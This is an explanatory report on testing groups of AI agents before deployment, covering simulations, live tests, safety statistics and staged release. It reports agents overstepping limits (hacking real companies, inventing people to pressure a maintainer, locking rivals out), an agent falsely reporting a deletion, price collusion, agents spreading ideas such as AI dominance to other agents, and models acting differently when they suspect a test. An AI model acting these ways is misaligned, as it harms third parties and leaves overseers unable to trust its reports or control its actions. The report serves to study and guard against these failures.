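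The improvement did not last into the next models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one to start price collusion. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. A good result for one version of a model therefore does not reliably predict how the next version will behave.

News coverage of Claude Opus 5 can lead readers to confuse results from different tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that the model reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing suppliers' bids and breaking agreements with rivals. According to the Japanese news digest TechFeed, the record came from the test with one agent, so it does not show that breaking agreements with rivals increases profit. In the Arena round of 24 July, where it competed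 with other models, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

The number of broken agreements is not a good measure of harm either, because customers may be better off when a seller breaks a price-fixing agreement. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, a short news item, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and then undercut them. A tester should decide beforehand whether to measure harm to rivals, to customers or to the agent's own principal.

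Agents can also conflict when nobody intends them to compete. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the server software on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours, and says it based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

With every model, the agents soon treated the others as deliberate obstacles. They sabotaged one another's work, blocked one another's access and disguised their own programs. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict continued until time ran out. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled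 within two hours.

The 98 per cent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes, one agent locked the others out and only later reversed this and agreed to a truce. In a live system, the lockout might already have caused damage by then. Several groups on Mythos 5 also held a contest over which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

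None of the users had agreed to such a contest. In many other truces the agents asked a person to intervene, which would usually be better when instructions conflict. A tester should therefore record how the episode ended, whether the agents did any damage before they settled, and whether they asked a person to intervene.

### Ideas and biases that spread between agents

One agent can also change what the others are trying to do. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to others. In their first test, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One of them had instructions to spread an idea and could only send messages. The researchers had another model rewrite the instructions over many rounds and kept the versions that spread best. The test shows what a deliberate attempt can achieve, but gives little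 evidence of how often such ideas arise on their own.

An agent counted as a convert only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. The researchers found other measures, such as questioning the agents afterwards, unreliable. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread on most models. The idea that AI systems should dominate people spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass the idea on.

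The second test followed ideas along a chain of short meetings, each between two agents. The software wiped each agent's working memory between meetings, so an idea survived only if the agent had saved it in a file. This time the messages also asked agents to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency or run an unknown program. Agents that saved the message in the file that held their standing instructions converted the next agent in 55 per cent of meetings. Agents that saved it elsewhere did so in 17 per cent. At 55 per cent, a message would keep spreading as long as each convert met at least two new agents on average (1/0.55 is about 1.8).

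GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 were both fairly susceptible in this second test, although the idea of AI dominance had not spread among agents running on either model in the first. The results probably differed because the messages in the second test presented an action as useful instead of promoting an openly harmful belief, and because the agents had no other work to do. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with tasks spread the messages less, mostly because their work distracted them.

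Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped almost all of the spread, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that could overcome the warning. Their method also failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. They got moderate spread there only by adding conventional malicious software. They conclude that the risk is real but limited for now.

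The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats the incident reports as strong evidence that ideas spread between OpenAI's agents, because later agents picked up goals and methods from messages that earlier ones had left on a shared board. Anderson is more cautious, pointing out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged an existing inclination.

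This would also help reconcile the incident with the experiments. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly tried to pull agents away from their work, whereas the July messages offered help with a task the agents were stuck on. A team testing for this kind of spread should include a shortcut that helps agents with their own task, because testing only with an unrelated ideology may make the system look safer than it is.

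A warning may be less useful against a bias that no one can see in the messages. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first agent in a chain of six to love a three-digit number. For some numbers, this also made a model more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite, such as lions for 613. The researchers excluded every conversation that mentioned the animal, then asked each agent for its favourite animal.

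On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, numbers linked to lions made the last agent name a lion 3.1 times as often as it did without any conversation. Random numbers also raised the rate, so they are a fairer baseline. Compared with random numbers, lion-linked numbers increased the rate about 20-fold for the first agent and twofold for the last. The effect on the last agent was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

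The effect on truthfulness, a more important test than animals, was small. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers linked to true answers with numbers linked to false ones. The third agent correctly answered 74.2 per cent of questions about common misconceptions with the first kind and 73.8 per cent with the second. The model scored 78.7 per cent without any conversation about numbers, so the conversation itself reduced accuracy more than the hidden bias did. The study shows that filtering messages for harmful content can miss an influence, but it gives little reason to expect a large one in current systems.

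### From identical agents to mixed groups

Many of these tests use copies of one model in an invented setting, so one could reasonably object that they reveal little about real groups, where agents come from different companies and have different instructions. Anthropic partly agrees. It expects agents in real use to vary more in their behavior than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and presumably won't all be Claude. But it still expects many agents in the same situation to act more alike than people would. Its experiments cannot confirm this, since they did not include people or other companies' models.

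How much the objection matters depends on the failure. The job queue was overloaded because many agents made the same choice, so a mixed group might have done less damage. But price collusion does not require identical agents. Inc. reported that in an Arena round with Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel and told one rival that it was already coordinating with GPT-5.2.

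However, mixing models should slow the spread of some ideas. Messages that spread well on one model often failed on another, and the link between a number and an animal differs from model to model. But the duplicate order in the marketplace could happen whichever models the firms used.

Some real systems also consist of identical agents, such as a coding product that starts ten copies of one model to work on the same project. Tests with copies of that model closely resemble real use. For an open marketplace, testers can use identical agents to look for shared errors, then repeat the test with the mix of models, instructions and histories they expect there. If the errors disappear in the mixed group, the operator should still find out how many of its customers use the same model, because the mix can change.

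Even with more realistic groups, the setting is still simulated, and this may affect how agents behave. According to the news item on Opus 5, the models in the vending test knew they were in a simulation. Agents might behave worse because nothing is at stake, or better because they expect someone to check. A failure in simulation still gives a team something specific to investigate, but a clean result does not show how the same agents would behave with real customers and money.

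## Testing on live services and with human participants

A live test puts agents on working services, with real accounts and people whose responses aren't scripted. It can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. Testers decide what the supplier replies and when in a simulated marketplace, but on a working one an employee might misread a message, answer from a colleague's account or claim an authority they don't have. Agents can also keep their memory between days, so an instruction from Monday may still affect what they do on Friday.

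The testers give up some control in return. If an agent emails a stranger by mistake, they cannot undo it by restarting the test. They also cannot repeat the same week with one condition changed, so they may see a failure without learning what caused it.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test in early 2026 in which 20 AI researchers tried to make six agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. It also had a virtual machine that ran around the clock, an email account, and access to a Discord chat server with its owner, other researchers and other agents.

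Each agent had its own machine, where it could run any command, install software and rewrite the files that held its memory and instructions. The machines were separate from the researchers' personal computers, but the agents could still send email and post publicly on Moltbook. They seldom acted without a person prompting them, perhaps partly because the scheduling software kept failing.

The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. The two agents on Claude ran commands and moved files for a researcher who was not their owner, as long as the request did not look harmful. Another researcher told an agent called Ash that he was short of time and needed a list of recent emails. Ash gave him the sender and subject of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. A different agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number contained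 in an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email.

Ash also reported work it had not done. A researcher who was not its owner emailed it a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher pressed it and twice approved a more drastic step, Ash reset its own email program and said the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The reset had also disabled the agent's email until the owner set it up again.

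An agent's false report that it has completed a task can do more damage in a group of agents, because another agent may act on it. If a supplier's agent falsely reports that it has cancelled an order, the retailer's agent may buy the goods elsewhere. Testers should therefore check the mailbox or order book itself rather than rely on the agent's report.

In another case, lasting memory let a stranger control an agent over time. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. He could still edit the rules, and later added invented holidays with their own instructions. When he reminded Ash to check the date, it followed the instructions and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked. A test that wiped the agent's memory after each conversation would not have revealed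 this.

The researchers also asked two agents to answer each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, during which the agents began designing a system for coordinating their work. An earlier incident had prompted this test. An owner saw two agents replying to each other without end and shut one down, but later learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Testers need a log of what people do in a live test, or they may blame the agents for behavior that people caused.

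Sometimes the agents helped each other. One agent running on Claude warned the other that a researcher's request to move a file looked like an attempt to probe their systems. The second agent had already complied, but agreed to refuse such requests in future.

In another test, a researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that someone had stolen his Discord account. Both correctly rejected the claim. However, they checked it by messaging that account, which a real thief would have controlled, and then took each other's agreement as confirmation. A tester who recorded only whether the agents' answer was right would have missed the faulty check.

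### What case studies can and cannot show

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious weaknesses exist, which takes only one documented failure, and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Their paper describes 16 cases. Something went wrong in ten, two agents solved a problem together in one, and the other five mostly describe attacks the agents resisted. These counts don't give a failure rate of ten in 16, because the researchers were looking for failures and did not document every unsuccessful attempt to cause one.

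The failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded by starting a new private conversation, where the agent had no access to its earlier suspicions.

The cases also cannot show which model is safer, since the agents on Kimi and those on Claude faced different people and requests. Most of the failures involved one agent and one person, so they are better evidence of how agents behave with people than of how they behave with each other. Some of these failures may disappear as the software matures, but Shapira and colleagues expect others to last because a language model receives instructions and ordinary data as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

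The AI Village is a long-running observation of agents that share a chat, email and documents while they work towards goals. Failures there can happen without an attacker, as when the agents began a four-day search for a contact list that did not exist. A short test might have ended before anyone knew whether the agents would correct the mistake.

Still, the search happened only once, so nobody can tell whether the agents would have given up sooner if Claude Sonnet had reported that there was no list instead of creating an empty file. Live observation is useful for finding such questions, but testers can answer them better in simulation, where they could give many groups the same false claim and have one agent create the file in half of them.

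### Tests that reached outsiders

Even the small test by Shapira and colleagues had effects beyond the people taking part. The agent Ash published a post that named six researchers without their consent. After the test's two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner got it to email all its contacts a false accusation against a named person. Ash also tried to publish the accusation on Moltbook and failed only because the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

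Agents with hacking skills can do more harm. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had agents running on seven models try to break into two simulated computer networks, in order to compare the networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organisations. Agents running on Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

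AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

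None of the agents broke out of the sandbox, the sealed-off machine on which AISI ran them. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems but not people on the open internet.

The GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5. That is about one in five, but it is not a reliable failure rate. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. AISI is not certain when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

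The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They could have acted sooner with monitoring specific to the test, which AISI is now adding.

Unlike AISI, some developers did not know that the agents they were testing could reach the internet. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six involved test environments from an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies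 had left the connection open.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but even a failure this rare can reach real companies when a developer runs tests on this scale. The harm also extended beyond the systems the models were trying to enter, because Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems then ran.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that they were. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents in different tests, so they are only weak evidence that newer models behave better. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, larger search brought the total to four incidents, all in environments from the same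 partner.

Meta and Google had used Irregular too. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) an incident in which one of its models exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Google says the model stopped each time. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that the test's fictional target had the same name as a real business and that Irregular did not alert Google until late July.

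The breaches at the three developers are better understood as one correlated failure than as separate failures of their models, because all three relied on the same supplier, Irregular. The extent of the fault is less clear. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one problem in a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios.

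### A checklist for live tests

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises their advice to give agents only the access they need and to assume that agents will find mistakes in the setup. Those practices and the incidents above suggest six checks before a live test:

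- Someone other than the test's author has checked the isolation. This person tries to reach the internet from the agents' machines, repeats the attempt after every change, and makes sure that no invented company shares a name with a real one. If the agents need some internet access, the network should allow only listed addresses. The tester should also record the configuration of each run, so that anyone who later finds a fault can tell which runs it affected.
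- The affected services have agreed to the test. A platform's consent does not cover everyone who uses it, so the agents should be able to contact only people who have agreed to take part.
- The agents hold only test credentials. Their accounts should contain invented data, give access to nothing valuable and expire when the run ends. Testers should also delete whatever the agents leave behind, or later agents may use it, as they did in AISI's test.
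- Software outside the agents limits what they can spend and do. Limits on messages, storage and connections matter as much as a limit on money. In the test by Shapira and colleagues, about ten emails with large attachments were enough to put a mail server out of action. One of the models in Anthropic's tests scanned roughly 9,000 targets.
- A named person is watching and can stop every agent. The stop has to work on the machine or the account, because an agent may not carry out its own promise to stop. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would not reply any more, and then replied to the next person who wrote to it.
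- Outsiders have someone to contact. The agents' profiles should identify them as part of a test and give an address that reaches the person who can stop it. This may change how people treat the agents, but a stranger who receives a threatening message needs to know whom to call.

However, testers should not rely on outsiders to report problems. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first review had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The NIST practices include a channel for incoming reports, but they are written for the organisations that run tests. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga argues that the practices leave out the organisations that tests affect. His company works in this market, but the gap he describes is real. Duties to notify those organisations are separate from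 giving them a contact in advance.

Operators also need to repeat such checks after stopping agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want operators to confirm that monitoring, network limits and shutdown controls work before they restart any agents.

A live version of the duplicate-order test could meet all six conditions cheaply. The marketplace's operator agrees to the test, and the retailer, the broker and the supplier give their agents test accounts. The supplier lists an item worth a few dollars that only those accounts can see, so none of the other 197 agents can order it. The testers then hold back a confirmation, and someone at the warehouse counts the parcels. The spending limit has to cover two shipments, because otherwise the payment system would block the second order and the testers might conclude that the agents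 had handled the repeat correctly.

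## Deciding whether the test results justify deployment

After testing, the team has to decide how much freedom to give the agents. A long run without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, and the deployed system will differ from the tested one. Before seeing the results, the team should decide what failure rate it can accept, based on how much harm each failure would do. Otherwise it may find reasons to accept whatever rate the tests produced.

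### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the marketplace's testers run 300 independent episodes and the goods never ship twice. If each episode fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* episodes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. With 300 episodes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would see no failures in 300 episodes less than 5 per cent of the time.

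At 5,000 runs a day, the upper limit of 1 per cent means up to 50 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, but the team would need 15,000 episodes without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day. A single failure in the original 300 episodes would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. If the team then fixed the fault, it would have to start counting again, because the earlier episodes tested a different system.

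The limit also applies only to the conditions in the test. If the testers hold back a confirmation in every episode, the limit applies to orders with late confirmations. If 2 per cent of the 5,000 daily orders have late confirmations, those 100 orders would lead to at most one double shipment a day. Had the testers run 300 ordinary orders instead, only about six would have had a late confirmation. Even if none of those six failed, the failure rate for such orders could be as high as 39 per cent.

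### Agents that fail together

The rule of three needs independent trials, and agents in the same episode are not independent. They read the same messages and often run on the same model. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the total number of agents tested across all episodes, and *m* is the number of agents in each episode. The correlation *r* measures how similar the outcomes of two agents in the same episode are. At 0 they are no more similar than the outcomes of agents in different episodes, and at 1 all the agents in an episode succeed or fail together. With 300 agents in 30 episodes of 10 and *r* = 0.5, the effective sample size is 300/5.5, or about 55. Using 55 instead of 300 in the rule of three raises the limit on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 5.5 per cent.

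This combined limit is approximate because the formula describes how correlation affects the precision of an average, whereas the rule of three is based on the chance of seeing no failures. The team also cannot estimate *r* from tests in which nothing failed, because every outcome was the same. It can instead use a value from earlier tests that did produce failures, or count each episode as one trial. Thirty episodes without a failure give a limit of about 10 per cent. Counting episodes is also correct when the failure is one of the group as a whole, such as a double shipment.

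Correlation between agents' errors affects the damage they do as well as the statistics. Suppose each of the marketplace's 200 agents makes a certain error on 1 per cent of days. If the errors are independent, about two agents make it on a typical day. If they are perfectly correlated, all 200 make it together on about one day in 100. The average is the same, but 30 independent test days would have a 74 per cent chance of missing the joint failure.

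Anderson thinks that AI companies and outside evaluators underestimate the risk of many copies of a model failing together. Something in the environment that makes one copy misbehave is likely to affect others too, and a shared codebase or a popular website could expose many of them to it. A team should therefore work out what it would lose if every agent made the same mistake on the same day, even if the average failure rate looks acceptable.

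### From the test to real use

Running more episodes reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but it does not help if the agents behave differently in tests than in deployment. A model might do so if it recognises a test, and recent models seem to recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

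Anthropic's method relies on tools that read a model's internal activity, so it can detect when the model suspects it is being tested, even if the model never writes this down. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much this suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Without that information, even a large improvement is hard to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Better training may explain most of the fall, but some of it could come from the model recognising the test. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's greater suspicion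 of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI also lists test awareness as a limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra.

Adding more agents does not solve this problem, because if one copy of a model takes the marketplace for a test, the other copies probably will too. A better approach is to make the test resemble real work. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding product. In that simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

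A retailer could replay old orders in the same way and compare the results with those from an obviously artificial version. If the agents behave better in the artificial version, its results are a poor basis for deciding to deploy them. But a replay works less well for a group of agents, because the recorded messages from the broker and supplier don't change in response to anything new the retailer's agent does.

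The number and mix of agents in deployment can also differ from those in the test. Large tests are expensive because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so each test needs many repetitions. The agents also adapt to one another over time. A team that can afford to test only 20 agents should test groups of 5, 10 and 20 to see whether the failure rate rises with size. If the rate stays flat, that is encouraging, but a failure such as an overloaded job queue could still begin at 100 agents.

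Other companies can change their agents after the test. The broker might switch models, and Reid and colleagues note that a deployer cannot see which models its counterparties use unless the shared rules require disclosure. The retailer should therefore record the versions it tested and ask for the marketplace's terms to require notice of changes.

Even a developer's own evaluators may test a different version from the one it releases. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's system card, reports that the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released Mythos 5.2. This makes the test of research ability more conservative, but may not do the same for tests of behaviour.

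The retailer cannot test some counterparties at all. On a marketplace, the operator can require joint tests and provide a sandbox for them, as Reid and colleagues recommend. On the open internet, the retailer can only build stand-ins that drop order numbers, stall or lie. Tests with these stand-ins can support the claim that the retailer's losses stay below a fixed amount whatever the other side does, but they cannot show that strangers' agents are safe. The claim about losses usually depends on a limit enforced by software.

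### Making a safety case for a group

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long written them, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that their methods assume clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes. A group of agents may have none of these. The boundary changes whenever a new agent joins, so the safety case has to state which agents it covers.

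A safety case for the retailer's use of the marketplace might contain the following:

- Claim: for orders of up to $500, at most 1 per cent of late confirmations lead to a second shipment, and losses cannot exceed $20,000 in a day.
- Evidence: 300 clean episodes with late confirmations, tests of the supplier's check with repeated order numbers, and attempts to exceed the daily spending limit.
- Argument: the marketplace rejects any order without a number, the supplier's agent refuses repeats, and the payment system stops spending at $20,000 if both safeguards fail.
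- Assumptions: all three firms use the versions they tested, real delays resemble the simulated ones, and no agent can pay by another route.

The two parts of the claim need different support. The evidence for the 1 per cent figure is statistical, and its strength depends on how closely the test resembles real use. For the $20,000 limit, engineers can check directly whether the payment system enforces it. The retailer could also argue that its agents duplicate no more orders than its staff do now. It should then compare the worst days as well as the averages, because staff are less likely than agents to repeat one mistake across every order.

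Tests of single agents can support only part of this argument. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe, using a formal model in which agents call external machines and send one another numbers. But some facts about a single agent still hold in a group. If the payment system refuses any order above $500 from the retailer's agent, nothing the broker's agent writes can change that. However, another agent with a higher limit could still place the order for it.

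Failures in single-agent tests tend to recur in groups. An agent that obeys hidden instructions when tested alone will probably obey them in a group, although another agent might catch the mistake. Good behaviour when alone is less reliable evidence of how an agent will behave in a group. An agent that waits for approval when alone may stop waiting once other agents act first, and one that refuses a harmful task may help with it if other agents split it into harmless-looking parts.

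Anderson also criticizes safety cases that rely on evidence that current models do not pursue one hidden goal across many situations. He says these would fail because agents can adopt a new harmful goal from their immediate situation and spread it to others. He considers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report broadly reasonable about present risks, but expects many of its arguments to weaken as capabilities grow and developers train more agents together.

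### What developers' system cards add

Deployers often rely on a developer's system card for evidence they cannot produce themselves. The 2026 cards contain little evidence about groups of agents. Anderson had found only a few tests by late August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, adds to these with a section on unintended communication between agents, which takes up about two of the card's more than 70 pages. The section covers proactive searches and unintended engagement with messages from external agents.

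The cards published since then still concentrate on individual models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises its agent safety tests as tests of the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and in computer use. The card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries. These registries are shared environments, and Mythos 5 had used one to spread malicious software during an earlier test. But one model's tendency to publish such content does not show how other agents would respond to it.

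OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is the newest. The main findings that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also describe individual models, but one matters for groups of agents. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A retailer's agent that relied on such a report might wrongly believe an earlier order had been cancelled and order replacement goods. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

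Evidence is also scarce beyond these two developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes safety practices for multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research. Even a much fuller card could not give the failure rate for a particular marketplace, because the developer does not know which other agents, permissions and message formats the deployer will use. A card is more useful for choosing tests. For instance, the finding about obstacles suggests a scenario in which the supplier's agent cannot cancel an order and has to say so.

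### Releasing the system in stages

Risk assessors often refuse to approve agents whose possible actions nobody can list in advance. Reid and colleagues say that many systems never leave the experimental phase as a result. The usual solution is to restrict the agents until a conventional assessment can cover what they do. For example, the retailer could limit its agent to a few suppliers and prevent it from installing tools or opening new channels.

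Transaction limits reduce the damage from failures that testing missed. At 100 orders a day and a failure rate of 1 per cent, a limit of $500 per order keeps the expected loss to $500 a day at most. If all 100 orders failed on the same day, the loss could reach $50,000. A separate limit on total daily spending can cap this loss, but only if it covers all the retailer's agents together.

Using different models can also make agents less likely to fail at the same time. Anderson recommends that an agent monitoring others always run on a different model, ideally one from a different family. However, a group that mixes models needs its own tests, because agents on different models may misread one another.

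Human approval is most useful for orders that are expensive or hard to reverse. If each approval takes one minute, approving 5,000 orders a day takes 83 hours of staff time. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to check whether reviewers catch them.

A staged release combines these measures and loosens them as evidence builds up. The thresholds below are examples, and each retailer would need to set its own.

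| Stage | What the retailer's agent may do | Condition for moving on | Events that return the system to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised orders | Draft orders for an employee to approve | 300 clean episodes with late confirmations; reviewers catch 95 per cent of planted errors | A double shipment, or an order sent without approval |
| Small orders | Order alone, up to $500 each and $20,000 a day, from listed suppliers | 3,000 clean episodes; live behaviour matches the tests | Any party changes its model, or an agent uses an unlisted channel |
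| Larger orders | Order alone up to $5,000, with a higher daily limit | 15,000 clean episodes; clean tests with the expected number and mix of agents | The group outgrows the tested size, or several agents make the same error |
| Normal use | Order within the retailer's usual limits, with approval for large orders that cannot be reversed | Continued checks of the safety case's assumptions | Any event above, or a serious incident elsewhere involving the same model |

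Live orders alone would take too long to meet these conditions. At 100 orders a day, with 2 per cent of confirmations arriving late, the retailer would need 150 days to observe 300 late confirmations. It should keep simulating delays while the live system operates.

Developers also release models in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying customers "in the coming days". A few days can reveal common failures but provide little evidence about rare ones. Axios also reports that OpenAI kept the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic separates access by purpose. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos,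 the same model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology.

New evidence can also reopen a deployment decision even when the model has not failed a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", attributing the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. A deployer using an affected model should check whether its own safety case relied on the earlier estimate.

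The firms can return to testing without switching everything off. If the broker changes its model, for example, the retailer can go back to approving every order by hand while the three firms rerun the late-confirmation tests. If the new version drops order numbers, the retailer keeps approving orders this way until the broker fixes the problem.

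## Recording whom each agent acts for and who answers for it

The retailer can go back to approving orders by hand when the broker changes its model, but only if it knows which agent it is dealing with and whom that agent acts for. Owners need to settle four matters before their agents interact. Each running agent needs its own identifier, because thousands of other agents may run on the same model. Counterparties need proof of whom the agent acts for. They also need to know the limits of its authority, since an agent that does act for a real company can still order something nobody allowed it to buy. Finally, organisations have to keep the record of a transaction intact when work passes from one to the next. In the marketplace, the broker's agent dropped the order number, which was part of that record.

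### The RubyGems attack

In May 2026 RubyGems, the public registry where programmers share Ruby code packages, came under attack and could not tell who was attacking it. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) count more than 2,000 packages that agents submitted on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days, which also shut out programmers uninvolved in the attack.

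The Hacker News' *RubyGems Suspends New Signups After Hundreds of Malicious Packages Are Uploaded* (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was responsible for the uploads. The security company Socket examined more than 150 packages that copied public web pages from three London councils and stored them on RubyGems. According to The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026), Socket suggested that the packages might be registry spam, an experimental worm, a scraper using the registry for storage, or a deliberate test of how to abuse it. The scraper explanation was probably the closest, but it didn't identify anyone RubyGems could contact. Agents uploaded five more packages in late May and another 83 on 18 June.

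Kitts and colleagues published their case against OpenAI's agents on 11 September, four months after the attack. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone could have used that label. A detection program also classed a sample of the packages as written by AI, but it could not identify whose AI wrote them.

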